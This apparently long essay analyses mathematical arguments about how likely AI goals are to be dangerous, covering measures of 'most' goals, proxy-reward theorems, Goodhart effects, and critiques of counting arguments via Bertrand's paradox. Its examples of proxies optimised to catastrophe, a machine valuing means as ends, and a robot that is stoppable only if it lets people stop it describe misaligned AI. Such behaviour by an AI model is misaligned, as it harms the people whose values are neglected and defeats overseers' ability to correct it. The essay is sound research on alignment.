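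The result isn't reassuring either. The proof works for every outcome, so the set of goals that peak at the *worst* outcome for people isn't shy. If we subtract |x − c| as well as v, then c becomes the only maximiser. So for each of the uncountably many outcomes, the goals with that outcome as their only maximiser form a set that isn't shy, and no two of these sets overlap. In finite dimensions, at most countably many disjoint Borel sets can have positive volume, so being "not shy" is a much weaker property than having positive volume. Randall Dougherty and Sławomir Solecki found similar uncountable families in much more general settings.

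A goal can also be imperfect without being dangerous. In the example, a goal that peaks at 0.501 is imperfect but still gives people 0.998 out of a possible 1. Marklund and colleagues criticise theoretical work on AI for measuring performance against the best possible result, since an agent can fall short of this and still be a great benefit. The same criticism applies to the result that perfect goals are meagre.

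### Shifting a prior

The argument about steep peaks also shows that we can make any prior on C[0,1] overwhelmingly safe or overwhelmingly dangerous by adding the same function to every goal. For any such prior, some compact set K has probability at least 99.9%. If we choose an outcome a with f(a) > η and subtract w(|x − a|) + |x − a| from every goal, all the goals in K then peak only at a, so at least 99.9% of goals are safe. If we choose an outcome b with f(b) < η instead, at least 99.9% are dangerous.

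With Brownian curves, adding a function made of straight lines is enough to make almost all goals safe or almost all dangerous. If we subtract 20|x − 1/2| from every curve, the share of safe goals rises from 6.4% to over 99.99%. If we subtract 20x instead, over 99.99% are dangerous. We can think of the added function as a crude model of developers pushing every goal towards some outcome, and the random curve as whatever they fail to control. The share of dangerous goals then depends on how hard they push, in which direction, and how large the random part is.

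Hunt and colleagues suggest a way to assign numbers to sets that are neither shy nor prevalent. For each probability measure with compact support, they take the lowest probability it gives to any translate of the set. The *lower density* is the highest such value that some measure reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. The *upper density* is defined the same way, with "lowest" and "highest" swapped. If the two agree, their common value could serve as the set's share of the space. For dangerous goals, however, the lower density is 0 and the upper density is 1, because we can shift any compact set of goals so that all of them are safe, or so that all of them are dangerous.

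### Smoother goals

The proof that S isn't shy relies on goals with a sharp corner at c. Suppose we allow only goals with a continuous slope, and count two goals as close only if both their values and their slopes are close. A smooth function that peaks at an interior point has slope 0 there, so every perfect goal satisfies g′(c) = 0.

The functions that satisfy this equation form a closed set, and adding εx to any of them gives a function outside the set for any nonzero ε, however small. The set is therefore nowhere dense. It is also shy, because if we add λx to any function, with λ random between 0 and 1, the slope at c is 0 for at most one value of λ. S is a subset of this set, so the perfect goals are now both meagre and shy, and the two notions no longer disagree. No translate of S contains both of the functions 0 and x, because no smooth function can have slope 0 at c both before and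 after we add x to it.

The result also depends on where c is. If people want the whole plot under grass, then c = 1, and a smooth function can peak at that end of the interval without having slope 0 there. Every function whose slope is within 1/2 of the slope of g(x) = x is increasing, so it peaks at 1. The set of perfect goals therefore contains a ball, so it isn't negligible in either sense.

Corners alone don't always cause a disagreement. The set S is convex, because an average of two goals that peak at c also peaks at c. *Haar-I sets* (2018) describes Eva Matoušková's result that in a *reflexive* space (a class that includes every Hilbert space), a closed convex set is shy exactly when it is nowhere dense. Every non-reflexive space has a nowhere dense closed convex cone that contains a translate of every compact set. In C[0,1], S is such a cone. *Haar meager sets, their hulls, and relationship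 to compact sets* (2016) proves that in separable reflexive spaces, convex nowhere dense sets are also Haar meagre.

One Hilbert space of goals contains the functions whose slope may jump but has a finite average square. Distance in this space depends on the average squares of the differences in value and slope. As d shrinks, the amount a perfect goal falls between c and a point d away approaches zero faster than √d. Adding a tent of height ε√d and half-width d beside c changes the goal by roughly the same small amount for every d. If the tent is narrow enough, its height exceeds the fall, and the goal becomes imperfect. S is therefore nowhere dense, and by Matoušková's theorem it is shy.

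| Goals allowed | Best outcome for people | Perfect goals are meagre | Perfect goals are shy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All continuous functions | Anywhere | Yes | No |
| Continuous slope | Interior | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous slope | At an end | No | No |
| Slope with finite average square | Anywhere | Yes | Yes |

The result for thresholds is the same in all these spaces, because the safe goals and the dangerous goals each contain a ball.

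We could also return to all continuous functions but require values between 0 and 1. These goals form a convex set, so we can use the relative version of prevalence that Nilforoshan and colleagues applied to college admissions. To be shy in this sense, a set has to pass the test with arbitrarily small noise. For small noise we only need to subtract a small peak, which fits between 0 and 1, so the perfect goals still aren't shy. The goals in Cross and colleagues' continuous model, which must reach both 0 and 1, are harder to handle because they don't form a convex set. The average of two such goals with different maximisers may never reach 1.

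I don't know of a good reason to prefer one of these spaces for the goals of a machine, and C[0,1] has a further problem. Even if almost all continuous functions were dangerous goals, the exceptions might include every goal that a neural network with continuous activation functions (the simple functions that its units apply) could compute. For a network that takes in x and puts out a value, if we fix the layout and limit the size of the weights, the functions it can compute form a compact set, which is both nowhere dense and shy. There are countably many layouts, and we can raise the limit in countably many steps, so the goals that finite networks of this kind can compute exactly form a set that is both meagre and shy.

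### Countably many outcomes

In the finite count, every outcome has the same chance of being best. Letting the number of outcomes go to infinity does not avoid the need for curves, because there may then be no best outcome. Suppose there are countably many outcomes, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The first outcome is best only if none of the infinitely many others has a higher value, which has probability 0. The same is true of every other outcome, and a countable sum of zeros is zero, so almost surely there is no best outcome. The values get as close to 1 as you like without reaching it.

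If there are infinitely many outcomes, any prior that stays the same when we permute them gives each outcome the same probability of being the single best one. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so they must all be 0. This is true even if the values aren't uniformly distributed.

Cross and colleagues' definition of η-catastrophe still makes sense here, because it only requires the optimiser to approach the highest value. Suppose good outcomes are worth 1 to people, bad ones are worth 0, and η is 1/2. If half of N outcomes are bad, then half of all goals are catastrophic, however large N is. If infinitely many outcomes are good and infinitely many are bad, almost no goals are catastrophic. The definition requires every optimiser to do badly for people, but almost every goal gives some good outcomes values as close to 1 as you like, so an optimiser could choose only good outcomes. If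 only ten outcomes are good and infinitely many are bad, almost every goal is catastrophic, because it gives the best of the ten a value below 1 and a powerful optimiser will choose a bad outcome with a higher value. With infinitely many outcomes, the result depends on whether the number of good ones is finite, not on the share that are bad.

We can restore a best outcome by giving up the symmetry. For example, let the value of outcome n be uniform between 0 and 1/n. The values shrink towards 0, so one of them is the highest. But outcome 1 is best for about 70% of goals, so whether most goals are dangerous depends on which outcome we list first.

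## Theorems about goals that nearly match human values

Developers try to give an AI goals like ours and test it before release, rather than picking its goal at random from C[0,1]. So even if most possible goals are dangerous, we mainly need to know about *proxies*, the goals that pass some test of resemblance to human values.

A theorem could show that at least one bad proxy passes a test, that every proxy that passes is bad, or that the proxies that pass are bad on average. The first kind of theorem would hold even if only one of a trillion passing proxies were bad, and developers could reasonably ignore that proxy.

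We can't expect a proxy to agree with people about everything. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues studied pairs of reward functions that are *unhackable*, meaning that no change of policy raises the expected value of one while lowering that of the other. Cross and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that essentially no such pairs exist. For example, suppose people value three end states at 1, 0.5 and 0, while a machine values them at 1, 0.6 and 0. Both rank the states in the same order. But a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst is worth 0.55 to both, so people prefer the gamble to the middle state, while the machine prefers the middle state. Some gamble causes a disagreement like this unless the machine's middle value is exactly 0.5, so if we pick that value at random, the pair is hackable with probability 1.

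This is true of almost all proxies, but it isn't alarming. If the machine in the example can bring about any of the three states, it chooses the one people like best.

### Leaving something out

Some proxies ignore something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. People always prefer more of each attribute, but increasing any attribute uses up limited resources. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and a robot gradually changes the world to maximize the proxy.

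"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the state of the world converges, every attribute omitted from the robot's proxy goal ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends posts. People care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. Suppose no score can fall below 0. The system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue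 and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem applies to *every* proxy that omits an attribute and increases with the attributes it includes. For any level of human value, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings human value down to that level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that, among the worlds that resources allow, those above any given level of human value form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. They also prove that if this compactness condition fails, the conclusion is false for some proxy.

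Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose people value the sum of happiness x and beauty y, resources require 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both attributes started at 3, people are worse off, because the total has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, people are better off, because the total has risen from 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that optimisation makes things worse. The theorem would guarantee a disaster only if beauty could fall much further. For example, if beauty could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7.

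The condition is too strong because no utility function with a lower limit satisfies it. If we used an increasing function to map x + y into the range from 0 to 1, people would rank all worlds exactly as before and the robot would do the same things, but the theorem would no longer apply.

Neth's alternative, *actual balance*, requires that some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today, and that every possible world with this attribute at its lowest level is worse than today's world. Any proxy that omits the attribute then leaves people worse off in the long run, because the robot drives the attribute to its lowest level. In the example, actual balance holds if both attributes start at 3, since a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, and it fails if both start at 2.

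This version makes the required assumption much clearer, and the assumption is plausible for many attributes. No amount of advertising revenue would make up for a complete lack of well-being. But both versions also assume that every good thing competes with every other for resources, when some goods help to produce others. A robot that cares only about a factory's output has no reason to minimize the workers' health as long as healthy workers produce more. It might do so once it can run the factory without them, so the assumption of competition becomes more realistic as machines become more capable.

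Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the robot has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, people can choose a proxy whose every increase also benefits them. They also show that if people can keep changing which attributes the proxy includes, the process can converge to the best possible world. Neth objects that to choose the attributes correctly, people would have to measure everything they care about, and then they would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding plan is to stop the robot whenever things seem to be getting worse, but this guarantees much less and works only if the robot lets people stop it.

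### The right attributes in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues consider the case where developers include everything that people care about, and the proxy increases with each of these attributes. They assume that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. Optimising such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of combinations where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some combination on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

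The proof uses a surface that passes through a bad combination on the frontier and touches no other possible combination. Moving along the surface never improves one attribute without worsening another, so a machine could value all the points on it equally while still wanting more of every attribute. For such a machine, the bad combination is the single best one available.

Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. At least one proxy goal that increases with both would still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely. Suppose each attribute has a score, the two scores can add up to at most 1, and an outcome's value to people is the lower score plus 1% of the sum. The best the restaurant can do is score 1/2 on both, which is worth 0.51. Scoring 1 for meals and 0 for satisfaction is worth 0.01.

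A very simple proxy can lead there. If the machine maximises 2 × meals + satisfaction, it puts everything into meals and people get 2% of the best possible value. If it maximises 2√meals + √satisfaction, which also gives meals twice the weight of satisfaction, it chooses scores of 0.8 for meals and 0.2 for satisfaction, and people get 41%. The theorem shows that a bad proxy exists, but to find out how common bad proxies are, we would have to know which shapes training tends to produce.

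*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an error that seems more natural, in which a machine comes to value a useful step for its own sake. The machine can move from an instrumental state to a final goal that brings a large reward M, but it must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose its proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each time step spent in the instrumental state. If a round trip through the final goal takes 100 time steps, pursuing the goal brings only about M/100 per time step, so the machine stays in the instrumental state and never reaches the goal.

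Whether this error is small depends on the scale, as it does with overvaluing green tea, Thorstad's example of a slight misalignment. M/20 is small compared with the one-off reward M, but it is five times the long-run average that the machine could get by pursuing the goal.

### Agreement at nearly every outcome

Developers could instead compare the machine's values with ours one outcome at a time. In Cross and colleagues' finite model, there are N states with values between 0 and 1, and a proxy passes the test if it differs from the human value function f on at most a fraction β of them. Suppose f isn't constant and is below 1 at every state. Then a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β is at least 1/N. One example copies f but changes the worst state's value to 1. If β is below 1/N, only f passes.

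The four states of the railway junction from earlier are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to people. The machine's values differ from these only for the crash, so it passes any test that allows disagreement on 1/4 of the states. A railway with 20 switches has 2<sup>20</sup> settings, or over a million. If inspectors compared the machine's values with people's at 10,000 random settings, they would miss a single wrong value about 99% of the time.

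The theorem changes if people rate some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then rate every perfect state below 1, because otherwise some optimiser could choose a perfect state that the proxy also rates 1. With M perfect states and at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least (M + 1)/N.

Both results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely an error is to produce one. Suppose an error replaces the value of one of the junction's four states, chosen at random, with a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The resulting proxy is catastrophic only if the chosen state is the crash and its new value is above 0.9, which has probability 2.5%. If the machine maximises the proxy perfectly, people get 0.825 on average, not far below the 0.9 they could have had.

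The same kind of error does far more damage when there are many states. Suppose there are 2<sup>20</sup> states, none worth more than 0.9 to people, and the proxy gives new random values to 0.1% of them, chosen at random. The probability that none of these roughly 1,049 new values is above 0.9 is about 10<sup>−48</sup>, so the state the proxy ranks highest is almost certainly a wrongly valued one. Since the errors fell at random, this state is as likely to be bad as any state picked at random. A perfect maximiser therefore does no better with this proxy than with a completely random goal, even though the proxy matches human values on 99.9% of states.

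This argument supports a claim about nearly all proxies, but only if the errors are large and unrelated to each other. If the error is at most ε at every state, people lose at most 2ε, as in the green tea example. The argument also fails if some states are worth exactly 1 to people, because a wrong value can then tie with a perfect state's value but never exceed it. That exception requires the machine's scale to have exactly the same maximum as ours, which seems unlikely outside the model.

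### Spikes too thin to find

In the continuous model, developers sample states at random, and a goal passes if it differs from f by more than α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy passes for every f in the model, however small α and β are.

We can carry out their construction for the plot of land, where people value having a share x of it under grass at f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 1/2|. Let α be 0.01 and β be 0.001, and suppose the developers sample x uniformly.

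- Trim f slightly, so that it never goes below 0.005 or above 0.995.
- Add a spike that rises to 1 at x = 0, the bare plot, and has a width of 0.0003.
- Add a dip to 0 somewhere else, with a width of 0.0006, because every goal in this model has to reach both 0 and 1.

The new goal is within 0.005 of f except on a set of total length 0.0009, so it passes. Its only maximiser is the bare plot, which is worth nothing to people.

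A weak optimiser would rarely end up in the spike. If the Boltzmann optimiser starts with all values of x equally likely, the probability of ending up there is less than 1% at power k = 1,000, and people get about 0.99. At k = 3,000, the probability is about 98%. More sampling doesn't solve the problem, because a thinner spike would pass the stricter test. If the developers also always check the worst state, they can rule out a fully catastrophic proxy, but there can still be a spike over a state that is almost as bad.

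Cross and colleagues write that they have "only shown the existence of catastrophic proxies" and have not shown that these are likely. They describe the spiky proxy as unnatural, and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned with people. Assigning a probability would require a prior, and they suggest one that favours simple functions.

Category and prevalence can't provide the missing probability, for the same reason as before. If goals don't have to range exactly from 0 to 1, the goals that pass include a ball of terrible goals around the spiky goal and a ball of excellent goals around f.

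Limiting the steepness of goals would help in this example. If no goal has a slope above 10, a spike over the bare plot must disagree with f on at least 8% of the interval, and random sampling would quickly find it. This protection fails when the world has many degrees of freedom. In a 100-dimensional cube, a spike with the same slope fits inside a ball of radius 0.1, which fills less than 10<sup>−100</sup> of the volume, so random tests would almost certainly miss it. Developers would do better to search for the states that the machine values most, since a dangerous spike has to be there.

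### How many bits a safe goal needs

Marklund and colleagues do prove a result about averages. In their model, the machine doesn't know the designers' true reward function and maximises a proxy reward instead. The designers can build the proxy from code, human feedback or anything else. The result depends on the proxy's *mutual information* with the true reward, which measures in bits how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the designers communicate their preferences in a message of fixed length, such as a data set, the mutual information can't exceed the message's length.

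Their theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry if expected human value is to reach a safety threshold V. The amount is at least

(1/a) × [V log<sub>2</sub>(V/b) + (1 − V) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − V)/(1 − b))].

The baseline b is V̄ + σ/2 from the earlier definition of catastrophe, which is roughly how well a capable machine does with an uninformed reward function. The expression in square brackets grows as b falls, because safe outcomes are then harder to single out. The number a is the highest *attainability* of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.

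Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, that each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, and that we want a safe result at least half the time. In this case b is simply 0.01, so the expression in brackets is

0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(50) + 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33.

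Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

Suppose all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million boxes. Only the outcomes in one box will be attainable, and the designers don't know which box when they write the proxy. The machine will choose the outcome in that box that the proxy ranks highest. For a safe result half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half of the boxes, whereas a proxy with no information does so in only 1% of them. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per box. Knowing what is safe in one box doesn't help with the others, so the designers need at least 2.33 million bits in total.

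The conclusion describes the average result of every method of producing proxies that conveys too little information. A particular proxy could still turn out well by luck.

The 2.3 million bits required are only about 0.29 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. The requirement depends most on attainability. If attainability were one in a trillion, the designers would need about 290 gigabytes. The share of safe outcomes matters much less, since reducing it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the requirement only from 2.3 to 9.0 million bits. All these figures are minimums, and a proxy can meet them and still be unsafe.

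Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is hopeless for their coding agent, because the full record of a single outcome might take terabytes to write down and the designers would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. The comparison with terabytes seems too pessimistic. By their own analysis, the expression in brackets depends on how many bits it takes to single out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to write one down. For example, if one record in 2<sup>100</sup> is safe, 100 bits are enough to single out a safe one, however long the records are.

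### Treating human values as noise

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If the designers tell the machine that a blackout on Monday is bad, it learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Without independence, far less information from the designers can be enough. Suppose that either all the even-numbered outcomes are safe or all the odd-numbered ones are, and that the machine can always attain some outcome of each kind. One bit is then enough, even if each outcome is attainable with a probability of only one in a million.

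They therefore extend the theorem to a world where outcomes form groups. Rewards are the same within a group and independent between groups, and the machine knows the groups. The formula stays the same except that a is now the highest attainability of a *group*, meaning the average probability with which a capable agent can bring about one of its members. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, so the group is no easier to attain than a single member.

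At the opposite extreme, suppose a group has ten million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. The probability that at least one is attainable is 99.995%. If all groups are like this, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits. Reality is presumably somewhere in between. An operator can't bring about one exact record of next year's events on the grid, but can quite reliably bring about some record in which the lights stay on. This suggests that for many of the distinctions people care about, the groups are much easier to attain than any one of their members.

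How far a machine can generalise from examples of human preferences is partly an empirical question, and *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) offers a framework for studying it. The framework uses a family of proxies instead of one, each with its own data, error measure and limit on acceptable error. The machine learns from some of these proxies, and researchers test whether it also succeeds on the others. If rewards were independent across outcomes, researchers could infer nothing from success on one set of outcomes about the rest.

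Marklund and colleagues' theorem treats human values and the environment as random, but the machine's goal can be fixed. A fixed goal such as maximising paperclips carries no information about human values, so the theorem implies that it does badly on average over all the values people might have had. Similarly, a present for a stranger whose tastes could be anything will probably disappoint, even if you didn't choose it at random.

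This approach needs a prior over human values instead of a prior over AI goals. Assuming independent rewards treats our preferences as noise, but developers already know a great deal about them, such as that nearly everyone wants to stay alive. If the prior includes that knowledge, a reward function can use it without any further message from the designers. This raises the baseline b and reduces the information the designers still have to provide.

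### Less optimisation

Marklund and colleagues' result about limited machines, mentioned earlier, is more encouraging. They consider a machine that is penalised for moving away from the policies people would choose with no information about the environment or the true reward. The smaller the weight on the proxy relative to this penalty, the less the machine optimises. They prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy carrying at most that many bits, given some positive weight, leaves people better off than they would be without the machine. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may be better than others.

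The proof uses a reward that mixes random noise with a very faint copy of the true reward. When optimisation of this reward begins, expected human value rises at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true performance.

The gain can be tiny. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and the proxy identifies the better one 51% of the time. This proxy carries about 0.0003 bits of information, and a machine that favours the policy that the proxy ranks higher does slightly better than a coin toss. The theorem shows that a useful combination of proxy and weight exists, but it does not give designers a way to find the right weight.

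Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting optimisation. One proposal they mention is the *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best. On the railway with 2<sup>20</sup> settings, a machine that chose at random from its top 1% would have about 10,486 settings to choose from. If one of those were wrongly valued, the machine would pick it about 0.01% of the time. Even if all 1,049 wrongly valued settings from the earlier example were in the top 1%, it would pick one of them only 10% of the time. However, it would also rarely pick the best setting.

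*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It contains no new theorem on this but draws on results by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Adrien Majka on what happens when we keep only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. The outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the error, the difference between the proxy and the true goal.

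Suppose we score a million candidate systems, and each score is the system's true value plus an independent error. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the system with the highest score has a true value of about 3.4 on average, far above the mean. If each error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x<sup>2</sup> for every x above 1, the largest error is typically around 1,000, so the winner is nearly always the system with the largest error. Its true value is about 0 on average, no better than a random pick. If large errors are also more common in systems with low true value, selecting more strictly lowers the expected true value, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues call this the strong Goodhart regime.

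When the errors are independent, whether the result is a disaster depends on what an average candidate is like. If nearly all candidates would be disastrous, the winner would be too. But the candidates here are systems that training might produce, and most of these could be harmless even if most conceivable goals are dangerous. Expected true value also can't fall without limit if human values have a lower bound, as they do in most of the models above.

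Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many aspects of the world unconstrained and the error could grow along any of them. They also argue that nobody can determine the regime in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution about optimising hard, but a much weaker reason to think the strong regime is likely, because if we can't know how the errors behave, we can't know that they behave badly.

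## From "most goals" to "probably": indifference and typicality

A proof that nearly all goals are dangerous under some measure is evidence about a particular machine only if we have a reason to treat its goal as a random draw from that measure. People who count goals often justify this with the principle of indifference, under which all possibilities are equally likely by default.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue that even dice don't support the principle of indifference. People make dice so that each face comes up a sixth of the time, and would stop using dice that didn't. If we apply indifference to the angles at which a die can come to rest, we should expect dice to balance on a corner often, but they almost never do.

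Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle about the principle in 1889. If we draw a chord at random in a circle of radius 1, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle?

- We could pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
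- We could pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The triangle's sides are 1/2 away from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out. The probability is 1/2.
- We could pick a random point in the disc and draw the chord that has its midpoint there. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint is in the inner disc of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

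In a circle of radius 1, a chord's length depends only on its distance d from the centre. Picking a random point on a radius makes d uniform, picking a random midpoint makes d<sup>2</sup> uniform, and picking random endpoints makes the angle whose cosine is d uniform. Each method applies indifference to a different description of the same chord. We face the same choice with goals, because we can describe them by the values they assign to outcomes, the values they assign to histories, or the weights of a network.

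### Two attempts to repair the principle

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that Bertrand's question has a single answer. The question doesn't specify the size or position of the circle, so the answer shouldn't change if we shrink the circle or move it. One way to picture this is to throw long straws onto a floor from far away and look at the chords they make in circles drawn there.

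Choosing random endpoints fails this test. If we keep only the chords that also cross a concentric circle half the size, about 48% of the segments inside that circle are longer than a side of its inscribed triangle, instead of a third. Choosing random midpoints fails too, because in a tiny circle away from the centre the share is close to 1/2 instead of 1/4. Only choosing a random point on a radius passes, so Jaynes's answer is 1/2. He and a colleague threw straws onto a circle on the floor, and the lengths of 128 chords closely matched the prediction.

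Someone who chooses a chord's endpoints by spinning a pointer twice will still get a long chord a third of the time. The symmetry Jaynes used is therefore an assumption about how the chords are produced, and it holds for thrown straws.

To use this method for goals, we would need changes that leave the problem the same and are varied enough to determine the prior. Permuting outcomes is one candidate, and it leads to the symmetric priors from the finite theorems. But worlds with people and worlds without them appear very differently in the data developers use to train AI, so swapping the two changes the problem. Adding the same function to every goal is another candidate, but no probability measure on C[0,1] stays the same under all such shifts.

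Training does have some symmetries. In a standard network, we can swap two units in the same layer, along with their connections. The random starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for both units, so training is equally likely to produce either version. But both versions compute the same function, so we can't use this symmetry to work out how likely training is to produce a dangerous goal.

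The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a different repair in *Paradox Lost*, which Belrose and Pope quote. If one variable explains another, he says, we should apply indifference to the first. For example, suppose a cyclist rides 12 km at a constant speed between 12 and 24 km/h, which takes between 30 and 60 minutes. If speed is uniformly distributed, the ride takes less than 40 minutes with probability 1/2. If time is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/3. Speed explains time, so Huemer's rule gives 1/2.

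Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they think many people who worry about AI implicitly hold something like it. These people picture a machine that stores a goal in one place and a general ability to achieve goals in another, so that the goal explains the machine's behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this *goal realism*. They think a machine more likely learns many habits, each suited to certain situations, which people afterwards describe as a goal.

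Even if goal realism is true, counting goals runs into trouble under Huemer's rule, because the training data, the training method and the random starting weights explain which goal ends up in the machine. Developers choose the data and the method, and a random number generator with a known distribution supplies the weights, so we don't need indifference for any of these. Together they determine the probability that training produces a dangerous goal, but we can't find that probability by counting goals.

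### "Every reasonable measure"

Defenders of counting can give up indifference and argue that the choice of measure doesn't matter. In the LessWrong discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter agrees that any count needs a measure, but argues that AI cares about something other than human values under all the measures that seem reasonable or that people can define reasonably well. In another LessWrong exchange, a defender of counting argues that friendly goals become common only if the measure includes a lot of very specific information.

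We can test this kind of reply on Bertrand's chords by asking whether an event that is rare under one method is also rare under the others.

| Event | Random endpoints | Random point on a radius | Random midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than the triangle's side | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Within a millionth of a radius of the centre | 0.6 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| More than 0.999999 of a radius from the centre | 900 in a million | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

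A chord almost never passes that close to the centre, whichever method we use, so the reply works here. Chords very near the edge are 900 times as common when we pick random endpoints as when we pick a random point on a radius. They are still rare, but a larger factor could make them common. So whether the measure matters depends on how rare the event is and how much the measures can differ.

We also need to define a "reasonable" prior without referring to friendliness. If we reject priors because they make friendly goals likely, then friendly goals are rare under every reasonable prior by definition. We could require a prior to contain no specific information about people, but developers put a lot of that information into their systems. Such a prior may describe what we should expect before training, but we want to know what happens after.

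The defender in the second exchange largely accepts this. Using numbers they said were invented for illustration, the defender gave a random superintelligent network a 1 in 10<sup>9999</sup> chance of being friendly. They raised the chance to about 20% if developers start from a network trained on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. On this view, counting gives a starting probability, and almost all the work is finding out how training changes it.

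An opponent answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny share would give it legs. Yet most of the animals that actually exist at that level of intelligence have legs, because evolution favoured legs. The example shows that a tiny share of the possibilities can have a high probability, but it doesn't show that training favours friendliness in the same way.

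Some defenders make the weaker claim that *almost any* measure makes friendly goals rare. To make "almost any" precise, we need a measure over measures. Suppose again that there are a million outcomes, of which ten are good, and that a prior gives each outcome a probability of being the machine's favourite. If we draw these million probabilities uniformly from all lists that add up to 1, the ten good outcomes get a total of 0.001% on average, and almost never much more. But if we group the outcomes into four classes, one good and three bad, and draw four probabilities in the same way, the good class gets more than half the probability in one case out of eight. With only two classes, good and bad, it does so half the time.

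So counting priors raises the same problem of how to group the outcomes. It still requires choosing a prior, since any probability distribution over priors averages to a single prior.

### A bound for a whole class of priors

We can turn the reply into a theorem by saying exactly which priors it covers. Choose a reference prior μ, for example a symmetric one, and let p be the share of goals that are safe under it. Now allow every prior that makes no set of goals more than C times as likely as μ does. Such a prior has a density h relative to μ, and h is at most C (except perhaps on a set of measure zero). If S is the set of safe goals, its probability under the new prior is

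∫<sub>S</sub> h dμ ≤ C × μ(S) = Cp.

Every prior in the class therefore gives the other goals a probability of at least 1 − Cp. If Cp is at most 1, a prior with density C on the safe goals and a lower density elsewhere reaches this bound, so we can't improve it without further assumptions.

With ten good outcomes in a million, p is 0.00001. If C is 1,000, at least 99% of goals are dangerous under every prior in the class. This is the kind of true statement the defenders want, and they can make it without settling on one prior. But the bound guarantees only 50% if C is 50,000, and nothing if C is 100,000.

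The dispute is now about how large C must be to cover training. If a developer draws m goals independently from μ and keeps the best, C can be as low as m. If the developer draws goals until one passes a test that only a fraction q of them pass, C is 1/q. If that test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining goals, C is 2<sup>10,000</sup>. The bound is then uninformative unless safe goals are rarer than 1 in 2<sup>10,000</sup>.

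In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a critic of counting gives an example of how quickly evidence can outweigh a count. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6. If we start with a uniform prior, the interval between 0.57 and 0.63 goes from 6% of the probability to about 95%. The posterior density peaks at about 26, so the bound on that interval's probability is 26 × 6%, which is useless because it is more than 1.

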